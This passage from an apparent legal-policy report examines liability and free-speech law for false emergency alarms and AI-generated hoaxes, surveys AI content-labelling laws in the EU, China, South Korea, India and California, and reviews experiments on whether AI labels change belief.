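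### AI developers

The company that made the speech-recognition model behind the app almost certainly did not know about the alert. It could be negligent if it had advertised the model as reliable enough for emergencies while knowing that the model often mistranscribed police radio. If it had warned customers to check the results, the operator that skipped the check would bear most of the blame.

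A developer is harder to blame when its image generator produces a fake picture of a fire for a prankster, because the prankster decided to present the picture as real. The Buffalo ruling shows how a person's deliberate act can break the legal connection between a technology company and the harm. A false post is much easier to foresee than a murder, but realistic pictures of fires have many legitimate uses, such as films and firefighter training.

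A chatbot's developer is more exposed to liability if it also runs the service, because it then gives the false answer directly to the user. If a chatbot falsely tells a family that officials have cancelled a flood warning, the family could stay home and die. Yet most laws against false alarms would not apply, because the chatbot reported safety rather than danger.

Claimants increasingly describe chatbots as defective products. The plaintiffs in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, did so partly to avoid Section 230 and free-speech defences, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, did not claim Section 230 protection. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* describes a lawsuit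 over a shooting at Florida State University, in which the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI's chatbot is a product that communicates directly with users, not a passive store of other people's information. A family misled about a flood could use the same reasoning, but would still have to prove that the chatbot's answer caused them to stay.

### Should carelessness be enough?

Legislators could extend hoax rules to people who are reckless or negligent, as Singapore's law on online falsehoods already does in part. The main objection is that this would discourage honest warnings, which are often uncertain. Suppose a hiker sees haze above a forest and thinks there is a 30% chance of a wildfire. The fire service would want the hiker to ring immediately, but a badly drafted recklessness offence could cover the call because the hiker knows the report is probably wrong.

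A carefully drafted law could reduce that problem by punishing only people who present a guess as a fact. It would spare the hiker who says "I think I can see smoke" but might punish someone who writes "The forest is on fire, I'm watching it burn." But frightened people do not choose their words carefully, and many would not know what the law allowed. The knowledge requirement is worth keeping for ordinary people, even though some careless ones will escape punishment. In the United States, the First Amendment may also limit how far the law can punish careless speech.

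The objection is weaker for companies that publish thousands of alerts, because they can measure their error rates, employ reviewers and decide in advance which alerts need checking. After the false shooting alert in Columbia, the city's police chief, Jill Schlude, said that any source claiming to be credible "must verify facts before reporting on events". A law that required this literally would stop an app from warning people about a fast-moving wildfire until officials had confirmed it, which might be too late. A better rule would require human review of the most alarming alerts and allow urgent ones to go out clearly marked as unconfirmed. Human reviewers also make mistakes, as the Doritos case shows.

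Changing Section 230 would not by itself establish liability. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2023 would have excluded generative AI from the law's protection, according to Fortune. Such a change would remove a defence, but the cyclist would still have to prove negligence or a defective product, and the *Bouck* plaintiffs lost even after overcoming the Section 230 defence.

A duty to correct is the easiest to justify. The law could require an operator that learns from the police that an alert is false to withdraw it within minutes and send a correction to every phone that received it. This would not deter honest warnings, because the duty would apply only after the operator had learned the truth. In the school example, it would have made the operator liable for leaving the alert up until 10:40, but not for the first 14 minutes, when many of the parents were already driving to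 the school.

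## When does free-speech law protect a false alarm?

American law generally lets the government punish people who knowingly raise a false alarm, if others would believe it and it is likely to do serious harm. The government cannot punish a statement just because it is false, nor can it punish a joke that nobody took seriously.

Shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre, an example people often use to explain the limits of free speech, comes from a case that involved no false alarm. In 1919, the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for distributing pamphlets against the military draft. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that free speech would not protect a man "falsely shouting fire in a theatre and causing a panic", as the University of Baltimore's *Schenck v. United States* quotes him. He used the comparison to argue that words can create a "clear and present danger" that the government may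 prevent. Crooked Timber's *Falsely Shouting Fire in a Theater* (2013), a history of the metaphor, calls it "profoundly misleading".

Justice Holmes's line about shouting "fire" in a theatre is a poor guide today because the Supreme Court has since narrowed his "clear and present danger" test, and the pamphleteer whose conviction he upheld would probably win. The popular version also leaves out the word "falsely", which matters because someone who shouts "fire" on seeing smoke may save the audience. Even Holmes's full sentence does not settle whether the speaker must know there is no fire, or how bad the panic must be.

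### The man who lied about a medal

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, told a board meeting that he was a retired marine with the Congressional Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about military decorations and allowed up to a year in prison for lying about that medal.

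In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six Supreme Court justices found that the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about receiving military honors, violated the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. Those six disagreed about how much protection lies deserve, and the other three would have given lies about military honors none, according to SCOTUSblog.

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for four of the six (FindLaw reproduces the opinion). He said governments may restrict speech based on its content only in a few traditional categories, such as fraud, defamation, incitement and "true threats", which are serious statements that someone intends to commit violence. Falsehood is not among these categories, so a government defending a law that targets falsehood alone must show that the restriction is necessary, that the lies directly cause the harm, and that nothing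 less restrictive would work. Kennedy found no evidence that lies like Alvarez's had devalued the medal. He also thought the truth was an adequate remedy, since people had already ridiculed Alvarez online and a fellow board member had called for his resignation.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, used a less demanding test, which asked whether the Act's damage to free speech was out of proportion to its benefits. Breyer thought lies about easily checked facts had less value than true statements, but he noted that a lie can sometimes do good, for example by stopping a panic. He also worried that officials would use a broad ban selectively against unpopular people. He thought Congress could have written a narrower law that required proof of specific harm or covered only the lies most likely to cause it.

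Kennedy and Breyer both left room for laws against harmful lies. Kennedy said his reasoning did not cast doubt on the laws against perjury, lying to federal officials or impersonating them, and he listed speech that presents a "grave and imminent threat" as unprotected. Breyer named the broadcast hoax rule and the federal hoax statute, section 1038, as examples of suitably narrow laws.

Breyer's remark helps defenders of hoax rules, but it did not settle whether either rule is constitutional, because nobody in the case had challenged them. The FCC made its own constitutional argument for the broadcast hoax rule in 1992. No court appears to have tested it, which is unsurprising if the FCC has never fined anyone under the rule.

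Kennedy's remedy of answering lies with the truth also works less well in emergencies. A reporter can expose a man's lie about a medal days later and little is lost. But if someone posts a fake clip of a bursting dam, families may already be on the road when the operator denies it 20 minutes later.

### Incitement and threats

*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) narrowed Holmes's test. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a rally that there might be "revengeance" against the government. It held that a state may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they aim to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. In *Bailey v. Iles* (2023), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, explained how strictly courts apply this test. In 1973, for example, the Supreme Court protected a protester who said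 that the crowd would take the street "later", because he was not urging anyone in particular to break the law immediately.

Most hoaxes do not fit the incitement test, because the actions they prompt, such as evacuating or calling the fire service, are legal. The test would matter if someone invented a murder by asylum seekers and urged a crowd to burn down their hostel that night. But a hoaxer who did not encourage a crime can still be punished for other reasons.

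*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned a man who had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted messages. The Colorado courts had asked only how a reasonable person would understand the messages. The Supreme Court held that, to convict someone of making a threat, prosecutors must also show the sender was at least reckless about whether others would find the messages threatening. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Kagan reasoned for the Court that people might avoid harmless speech if a misunderstanding could put them in prison.

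That ruling applies most clearly to a hoaxer who says, "I have planted a bomb." It does not settle what prosecutors must prove about someone who posts a fake picture of a hospital fire and threatens nobody. Suppose a student posts the dam clip, knowing it is false but believing that everyone will recognise it as a joke and nobody will flee. A law based on foreseeable harm could still apply, and it is unclear whether the First Amendment allows a criminal conviction in that case. The concern is probably weaker for the broadcast hoax rule, because a company that breaks it faces a fine, not prison.

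Georgiy Chipunov tried to apply *Counterman* to the federal hoax statute. In 2022 he called 911, said there was a bomb at a courthouse in El Cajon, California, and hung up. A jury convicted him a month before the Supreme Court decided *Counterman*, and he later argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he understood his statement was threatening. The Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected his appeal. It relied on an earlier decision that a hoaxer need not intend the falsehood to be believable, and said Chipunov had not challenged the statute's constitutionality. The Department of Justice urged the Supreme Court not to take his case, partly because the ruling set no precedent (*Brief for the United States in Opposition*, 2026). The decision therefore does little to settle how *Counterman* affects hoax laws.

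### Hoaxes that courts have refused to protect

Federal appeals courts have rejected at least two First Amendment challenges to section 1038. One came from Marc Keyser, who wanted publicity for his self-published book about anthrax. In 2007 he sent a newspaper a spray can labelled "ANTHRAX", and its staff evacuated the building. The FBI warned him not to do it again. The next year he mailed about 120 packages containing sugar packets labelled "Anthrax", and hazardous-materials teams responded to several of them.

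In *United States v. Keyser* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld Keyser's convictions for three of the hoaxes. The court said that false information about a terrorist attack is "not a simple lie", because it diverts emergency workers and makes people fear for their lives. It placed such false information in Justice Kennedy's category of speech that presents a grave and imminent threat.

Christopher Perez claimed on Facebook in April 2020 that he had paid someone with COVID-19 to lick everything in two grocery stores in San Antonio, Texas. He later said he wanted people to take stay-at-home orders more seriously. There was no sign of public panic, but the company that owned the stores assigned four employees to search thousands of transactions for two people the FBI had identified. According to FindLaw's *United States v. Perez*, the Fifth Circuit upheld his conviction because the posts were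 true threats. Perez also argued that section 1038 covered too much protected speech, including fictional films made to look like documentaries. The judges replied that nobody could reasonably believe such a film if its makers presented it as fiction, and that a person who spreads false information by mistake lacks the intent the statute requires.

Someone who posts a fake AI picture of a leopard near a school is not threatening to hurt anyone, so a prosecutor could not rely on *Perez* to punish them. The reasoning in *Keyser* fits better because it concerns the emergency response. But the Supreme Court has said that restrictions based on a "grave and imminent threat" are very hard to justify. A leopard beside a playground might count as such a threat, while a crocodile that only stops people kayaking for a day is a weaker case.

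### False-alarm laws that courts have struck down

On 4 August 2026, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a Puerto Rican law against false alarms in *Rodríguez-Cotto v. González-Colón*. The law applied during an emergency declared by the governor and punished people who knowingly gave a false alarm about an imminent catastrophe, if doing so put anyone at "imminent risk" or endangered property. The maximum penalty was six months in prison and a $5,000 fine, or three years in prison if the false alarm caused more than $10,000 in damage.

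The law therefore already required knowledge of falsehood and a connection to harm, two things that defenders of hoax rules usually emphasise. The judges still found it too broad. It did not define "risk" or "catastrophe", and prosecutors did not have to prove that the statement was believable, that it caused actual harm or that the speaker knew harm was likely. At the hearing, the government's lawyer suggested that prosecutors could decide whether to charge a comedian who announced that King Kong and Godzilla were coming to destroy the island. The law applied only during emergencies, but that did little to narrow it, since the governor could declare one by proclamation and the COVID-19 emergency had lasted three years.

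The judges compared the law with three narrower ones. The broadcast hoax rule applies only when foreseeable harm occurs. The federal hoax statute covers only believable information about listed crimes or the armed forces. The Model Penal Code, a draft that American states use when writing criminal laws, requires the speaker to know that the false alarm is likely to cause an evacuation, public inconvenience or alarm.

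The comparison suggests that a hoax law does not need every possible limit but does need more than a vague reference to risk. The Texas false-alarm offence is probably easier to defend than Puerto Rico's because it covers only reports that would ordinarily cause an emergency response, fear or disruption. Singapore's offence would almost certainly fail in an American court because it requires only that the sender knew the message was false. The federal statute's closed list does not cover the person with the fake leopard, but the list also helps the statute survive a constitutional challenge.

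Canada's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *R. v. Zundel* (1992). Ernst Zundel had published a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and prosecutors charged him with spreading false news. The offence covered a statement that the speaker knew was false and that "causes or is likely to cause injury or mischief to a ...", as quoted in Braun's *Social and Racial Tolerance and Freedom of Expression in a Democratic Society*. The court struck the offence down by four votes to three. Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote for the majority that the Canadian constitution protects all communication except violence, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Zundel Case*.

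The majority in R. v. Zundel was mainly concerned that almost any controversial claim might harm some "public interest". An offence can therefore still be too broad if the harm has no clear limits, even when it covers only claims that the speaker knows are false and that are likely to cause harm. Zundel's pamphlet also had nothing to do with an emergency, so the ruling is weaker evidence against a law on bomb or flood hoaxes than against a general ban on false news.

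### Two jokes and two arrests

On 20 March 2020, Waylon Bailey of Rapides Parish, Louisiana, wrote on Facebook that the sheriff's office had ordered deputies to shoot "the infected" on sight. The post included a hashtag asking Brad Pitt, star of the zombie film *World War Z*, for help (Reason, 2023). Bailey's friends joked along in the comments.

Detective Randell Iles saw those comments but arrested Bailey, without seeking a warrant, for the state offence of "terrorizing". By Bailey's account, as many as a dozen deputies came to his house in bulletproof vests with their weapons drawn. Nobody had complained about the post. The district attorney dropped the charge, and Bailey sued.

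A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit, comparing the post to falsely shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre. The Fifth Circuit reversed the dismissal in 2023, saying that the judge should have used the *Brandenburg* test and that Bailey had neither incited crime nor threatened anyone. It contrasted his "absurd" post with the Perez hoax, which named real stores, described a believable danger and led someone to alert the authorities. It also denied Iles qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violate clearly established rights.

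In England, Paul Chambers waited longer for a court to accept that he was joking. In January 2010, bad weather closed the airport he was due to fly from, and he tweeted that its managers had "a week and a bit" before he blew it "sky high". Five police officers arrested him at work and questioned him for eight hours, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Twitter joke trial* (2010). They suspected him of a bomb hoax, but prosecutors charged him with sending a message of a "menacing character".

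Chambers was acquitted on appeal in July 2012, two and a half years after his arrest. In *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), the High Court held that a message is not menacing if the people likely to see it would dismiss it as a joke. An airport manager had found the tweet five days after Chambers posted it, and the manager's superior had judged the threat not credible. The airport police did nothing except pass the tweet on to the local force. The court also said that someone who meant a message as a joke, even one in bad taste, would be unlikely to have the mental state the offence required.

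Both appeals courts considered how people had reacted. That approach protects obvious jokes more than realistic ones. The landscaper in Singapore also said he was joking, but his picture of a crocodile convinced two colleagues and started a search.

### The case for narrow hoax rules

The argument for a narrow hoax rule starts with *Alvarez*, which held that a statement does not lose protection just because it is false. A government therefore needs another reason to punish a hoax, and preventing public harm is a good one. If a false report of a fire sends three engines to the wrong side of town, people in a real fire may wait longer for help.

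The next premise is that corrections often come too late. This was true in Hawaii, where phone lines jammed and people began driving dangerously well before officials corrected the missile alert. But it is not true of every false claim made during an emergency. The First Circuit pointed out that a government can answer a false claim about masks by explaining the evidence for wearing them. The argument therefore supports a rule about sudden dangers better than one about everything people say during a pandemic.

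The knowledge requirement protects people who make a mistake, such as a hiker who mistakes haze for a wildfire. The foreseeability requirement protects people who say something false that nobody should be expected to act on, such as Bailey, who wrote about zombies. Requiring actual harm excludes believable hoaxes that caused none, and it gives a court more to rely on than an official's prediction.

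Together, these requirements make a good case for punishing someone who posts a convincing fake picture of a chemical leak and empties a town. Actual harm is the easiest requirement to drop. Section 1038 does not include it, and Breyer accepted that a law could cover lies that are very likely to do harm. The hardest to drop is the requirement that the speaker know the alarm is false, because without it the law could punish witnesses who were honestly mistaken.

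### Harm that depends on other people's reactions

One objection to punishing a hoax is that it usually does harm only through how people react to it. American courts are wary of punishing speakers for their audience's reactions, because a hostile crowd could then silence anyone by threatening to riot. The First Circuit cited this principle when it decided that Puerto Rico's law regulated the content of speech and so needed a strong justification.

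The principle has less force when the speaker has deceived the audience. A crowd that attacks a speaker understands the message and hates it. Parents who race to a school because of a fake shooting alert are responding as they would to a real one, and the hoaxer has deprived them of the information they need to choose better. It is fair to hold the hoaxer responsible for the parents' rush to the school, but less fair if one parent brings a gun and shoots a passer-by. The foreseeability requirement helps a court tell these cases apart.

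### Officials who decide what is false

Police and prosecutors are the first to decide whether a statement is false, and they sometimes work for the government it embarrasses. In 2017 the Puerto Rican governor's chief of staff publicly accused Sandra Rodríguez Cotto, one of the two journalists who challenged Puerto Rico's law, of lying after she published an exposé about the government, according to the ACLU of Oregon. Official figures can also be badly wrong. Puerto Rico's government put the death toll from Hurricane Maria at 64 for months, then accepted an estimate of 2,975 in August 2018. A reporter who wrote in early 2018 that thousands had died would have been right but would have contradicted the official figure.

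Knowledge requirements should protect such a reporter in court but may not remove the fear of prosecution. Rodríguez Cotto said the law hung over journalists "like a constant threat", according to the ACLU of Puerto Rico's *Federal Appeals Court Unanimously Strikes Down Puerto Rico's COVID-Era Censorship Law*. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Rodríguez-Cotto v. González-Colón* (2025) summarises the two journalists' argument that the law could censor even truthful reporting that corrected the government's misinformation.

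This fear is reasonable, given what has happened in other countries. The University of Georgia School of Law's First Amendment Clinic told the First Circuit that governments abroad had used similar laws to suppress news and dissent. In January 2021, for example, police in Zimbabwe arrested the journalist Hopewell Chin'ono for tweeting a report that an officer had beaten a baby to death. The police said the report was false. Chin'ono spent nearly three weeks in jail before he got bail, and in April the High Court threw out the charge because the offence no longer existed.

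Turkey's law is more troubling for defenders of harm-based rules because it includes some of the limits they recommend. Since 2022 it has punished people who spread false information about security, public order or health solely to create fear or panic, in a way that could disturb the peace. That December, a court jailed the journalist Sinan Aygül before trial over tweets alleging that police officers and soldiers had abused a girl. He had already retracted the story and apologised. These limits give little protection if prosecutors can infer an intent to cause panic from an unwelcome story and judges accept that inference.

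A rule limited to sudden physical events is harder for officials to abuse in this way. Engineers can check whether a dam has burst, and local residents can usually see for themselves. Deciding whether a report exaggerates the government's failures after a flood is much harder. But even a narrow rule can be dangerous where the government controls the courts, because officials can deny a real disaster and prosecute the people who reported it.

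### Safeguards before and after an arrest

In 2017, free-expression monitors from the United Nations and three regional organisations called for abolishing general bans on "false news" that rely on vague ideas. Their objection would apply much more to the old Canadian offence than to the British law on bomb hoaxes. The American cases suggest that a law should define the emergencies and harms it covers, apply only to believable claims, and exempt fiction and satire. Breyer also recommended limiting such laws to situations where lies are especially likely to cause harm.

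Those safeguards help most in court, which may be too late. Bailey never stood trial, but he was handcuffed at his home and named in news reports as a terrorism suspect. His right to sue is useful, but an appeals court did not confirm it for more than three years. Chambers had a criminal conviction for more than two years before he cleared his name.

Police could avoid some of these arrests by checking the legal requirements first. In Bailey's case, they could have read the comments, asked whether anyone had complained and telephoned him. A legislature could also require a warrant or a prosecutor's approval before an arrest over a public post, except when there is an immediate danger. Officers could still evacuate a school or search for a bomb while they waited, because neither requires an arrest.

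## What do laws written for AI content add?

Unlike hoax rules, AI-specific rules can apply before a fake harms anyone, give officials a way to check a suspicious picture, and bind the companies that make AI tools. They do much less about the person who makes the fake. Under the EU's law, for example, someone who posts an AI-generated picture of a burning hospital for fun has no duty to label it.

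Laws written for AI content take three main forms. Some require AI companies to mark content when their systems generate it, some require publishers or platforms to tell the audience that AI made it, and some ban deceptive AI content in a particular setting, such as an election campaign.

### Marking content at the source

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put a machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text those systems produce. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the requirement also covers companies outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. Source code and standard editing, among other things, are exempt.

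The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and that a provider that ignores the duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In July the EU delayed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 but did not change the substance of Article 50, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

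A company can mark a picture in two main ways. It can attach metadata that records which tool made the file and when. Software can read this record easily, but a screenshot does not keep it. The company can instead embed a watermark by slightly changing many pixels in a pattern that people cannot see but a detector can. Cropping or compressing the picture destroys part of the pattern, though the detector may still recognise the rest.

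Text is harder to watermark. A typical system uses a secret key to favour certain words whenever several would fit. A single favoured word could appear by chance, but over several hundred words a detector with the key can find more of them than chance would produce. A message such as "Fire at the hospital, stay away" is far too short for this kind of detection.

In June 2026 the EU published a voluntary code on how to comply, described in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed the part for AI providers. Google already has a watermark, SynthID, and is working with other AI companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Massin's *Google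 is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026). But the EU was still writing common technical standards on the day the December deadline passed, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that offer generative AI to tell users that AI produced the output, and to disclose this clearly when the output is hard to distinguish from reality. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act had been in force for 11 weeks when a man in Daejeon made his picture of the escaped wolf, but its duties apply to AI businesses, not to people who use their products.

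California's AI Transparency Act covers image, video and audio tools with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must embed hidden information about the content's origin, let users add a visible label, and offer the public a free detector. In 2025 legislators moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027.

### Labels from publishers and platforms

A hidden mark does not help someone looking at a picture on a phone, so Article 50 also requires a visible or audible label on deepfakes. The person or organisation using the AI system must add the label by the time somebody first sees the content. The EU's definition of a deepfake covers realistic fake places and events as well as people, so a realistic fake picture of a real hospital on fire would qualify.

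This duty applies only to professional use. The European Commission's example of what the Act excludes is a person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media, which is almost exactly what a prankster does. Somebody who regularly earns money from such posts counts as professional. If the South Korean cases had happened in the EU, the YouTuber in Busan who profited from fake police videos would have had to label them, but the man who posted the fake wolf for fun would not.

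Article 50 also requires a label on AI-written text that informs the public about matters such as public security, unless a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control. The crime app's alert that misreported a vaccination clinic as "Shots fired at high school" would have needed a label in the EU, because no employee had checked it. This is an advance on hoax rules, which would not apply to the operator's honest mistake. But the label would have told parents only that software wrote the alert, and many would still have driven to the school.

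China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, give platforms a larger role. Suppose someone uploads the hospital picture. If the platform finds an AI tool's metadata in the file, it must label the picture as AI-generated. If it finds no metadata but the user declares that AI made the picture, it must label the picture as possibly AI-generated. If it finds no metadata and the user declares nothing, but it detects signs of AI, it must label the picture as suspected AI-generated. The measures also require users to declare AI content and prohibit the malicious removal of labels.

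A user in China can ask an AI company for a picture without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The company must record who received the picture and keep that record for at least six months. After a hoax, the record could be more useful than the label. In the Tongyeong murder case, for example, the difficulty was finding whoever first posted the fake suspect's picture.

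India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Tools that create realistic synthetic content must label it prominently and attach permanent metadata. An earlier draft required the label to cover at least a tenth of the picture. Large social media platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic and use technical measures to check their answers. The amendment also cut the time for removing unlawful content after a court or government order from 36 hours to three, which is quick for a platform but still slow if a false alarm is causing an evacuation.

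| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers; professional users | Hidden marks; visible labels on deepfakes and some text | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marks from older systems |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users | Visible labels and metadata; platform checks; user declarations | 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses | Notice that output is AI-generated | 22 January 2026; no fines for at least a year |
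| India's amended online rules | AI tools and platforms | Labels and metadata; user declarations on large platforms | 20 February 2026 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Makers of large AI tools | Hidden marks; free public detector | 2 August 2026; platform duties from 2027 |

### Bans on deceptive content before elections

By June 2026 more than 30 US states had passed laws on AI in political messages, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most require disclosure, but a few ban some deepfakes. These laws seldom apply to false emergencies, but the lawsuits against them show how American courts treat rules aimed at synthetic content.

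California's AB 2839 prohibited certain "materially deceptive" pictures, videos and recordings about elections and let anyone who received one sue for damages. Christopher Kohls, who makes AI parodies of politicians, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee were among those who challenged the law. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), federal district judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections but struck the law down.

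Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that might harm a candidate but not fakes that might help one. He also found that it treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than other speakers, was too vague, and did not use the least restrictive means available. California had compared the law to defamation and fraud. Mendez replied that it covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, including vague harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects". He added that, unlike fraud, it did not require anyone to rely on the falsehood or suffer an injury.

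His reasoning could be used against a ban on AI-generated depictions of fake disasters, but it does not make every rule about likely harm unconstitutional. Appeals courts have upheld the federal hoax statute, which does not require actual harm either. It is also much easier to tell whether a falsehood diverted a fire engine than whether it damaged a candidate's electoral prospects.

Earlier in August 2025, Mendez had struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label some election deepfakes. The challengers argued that it would suppress political speech and conflicted with Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Mendez relied on Section 230, so the ruling gives little guidance on free speech. It suggests that American states may struggle to make platforms police fakes posted by their users.

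Minnesota's election law has survived so far, mainly for procedural reasons. The law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake shortly before an election without the depicted person's consent, intending to hurt a candidate or influence the result. It applies only if the sender knows, or reasonably should know, that it is a deepfake. Kohls challenged this law too, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his fake video of Kamala Harris without its parody label.

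In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block Minnesota's election deepfake law while a challenge to it continued (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026). The judges held that Kohls could not sue on the evidence he had presented, because his videos carried a parody label. A reasonable viewer would not take them for real, so the law did not cover them. Franson could sue because her unlabelled repost might be illegal, but she had waited 16 months before seeking an injunction. In December 2025 a trial judge had rejected an early attempt by the platform X to defeat the law, because X had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025). Neither decision settled whether the law is constitutional.

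The difference between Kohls and Franson also shows how easily a label is lost when people share a video. Kohls's original was labeled a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying so, and Franson shared Musk's post.

Minnesota has also banned companies from offering AI "nudification" tools, which create fake nude images of real people. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law was due to take effect. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the court as doubting that a company that feared irreparable harm would have waited so long. A ban on tools is easier to justify for nudification than for hoaxes, because nudification tools, unlike general image generators, have few legitimate uses.

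### The FCC's proposal on political advertisements

In July 2024 the FCC voted three to two to propose a disclosure rule for AI in political advertisements on radio and television. According to Pillsbury, a station would have to ask every political advertiser whether an ad contained AI-generated content. If it did, the station would have to air an announcement immediately before or during the ad and put a written notice in its public file of political ads. The suggested wording was that the message "contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence". Similar duties would apply to some cable and satellite programming.

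The proposal did not ban anything. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC chair, promoted it as a transparency measure, and the agency said it would bring consistency to a patchwork of state laws, according to TV Technology's *FCC Takes First Step in Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Content*.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) supported the proposal but thought the announcement was too vague. In its *Comment on Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024), EPIC pointed out that viewers would hear the same announcement for an AI-written jingle as for a deepfake of an opponent. A dishonest advertiser could add obvious AI graphics to an ad so that viewers would assume the announcement referred to those and trust a subtler fake. EPIC wanted announcements to identify the part that AI had made, and stations to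 record any watermarks.

EPIC also urged the FCC to restrict the most harmful AI falsehoods. It argued that the broadcast hoax rule and the policy against news distortion already applied to AI content as to any other content. That is correct, but the hoax rule covers only false information about a crime or catastrophe, and few political deepfakes report either.

Brendan Carr, one of the two commissioners who voted against the proposal, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024) that Congress had given the job to the Federal Election Commission. He also objected to the definition of AI-generated content, which included images, audio or video made with "computational technology". Almost any modern advertisement fits that description. Carr expected lawyers to tell their clients to put the announcement on every ad, which would make it useless.

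Carr's best argument was that the FCC could require a warning on television but not on a streaming service or social media, so viewers might conclude that an online ad without one was real. He also predicted that partisans would flood the FCC with complaints, and asked what would stop the agency from policing all kinds of broadcast content.

The free-speech group FIRE (2024) agreed that the FCC lacked the authority, that the announcements would probably mislead people and that political opponents would abuse the complaints process. It added that the rule would put stations in a difficult position because federal law requires them to run candidates' advertisements unaltered. S&P Global (2024) reported that the National Association of Broadcasters warned of unintended consequences, and that both it and the film industry's association worried that advertisers would move to platforms with no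 disclosure rule.

In *Comments on Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024), technology policy researcher Jeffrey Westling questioned the focus on AI. People judge a claim largely by who shares it and whether it fits what they already believe, Westling argued, so a campaign can deceive voters without a realistic fake. Westling accepted that disclosure might help, but only if the FCC worked with the Federal Election Commission so that disjointed rules didn't confuse viewers.

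The FCC never adopted the proposal. In October 2024 Carr said he did not expect a rule before that year's presidential election (Neenan, 2024, *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*), and he became chair the following January. Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads* says that the efforts of the FCC, the Federal Election Commission and Congress produced no national rules. In December 2025 Carr announced a different plan, to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). That month, 24 state attorneys general opposed an earlier FCC inquiry into overriding state AI laws (California Attorney General's Office, 2025, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

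### Do labels change what people believe?

Labelling content as AI-generated makes people somewhat more sceptical of it, even when it is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain in two experiments published in 2024. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. A label saying "false" had about three times the effect.

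If a council uses AI to draft a genuine flood warning, labelling it as AI-generated might make some residents less likely to leave.

Labels saying who wrote an argument had no detectable effect on its persuasiveness in a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford University, even though nearly all participants believed the labels. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies and told some that an AI had written them, some that a human expert had, and others nothing. The arguments moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 percentage points. This makes sense for arguments, which can be good whoever wrote them, but a picture of a fire is evidence of one only if a camera took it.

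In three experiments published in 2026, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of somebody confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first received a warning that the video was fake. The video still influenced many people's judgements of guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The samples were small, but the results suggest that labels may not cancel out what viewers have seen.

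Carr and Westling's concern about unlabelled content has some experimental support. In 2025, Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested labels on AI-generated images with more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe. Participants relied too much on the labels, becoming less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images.

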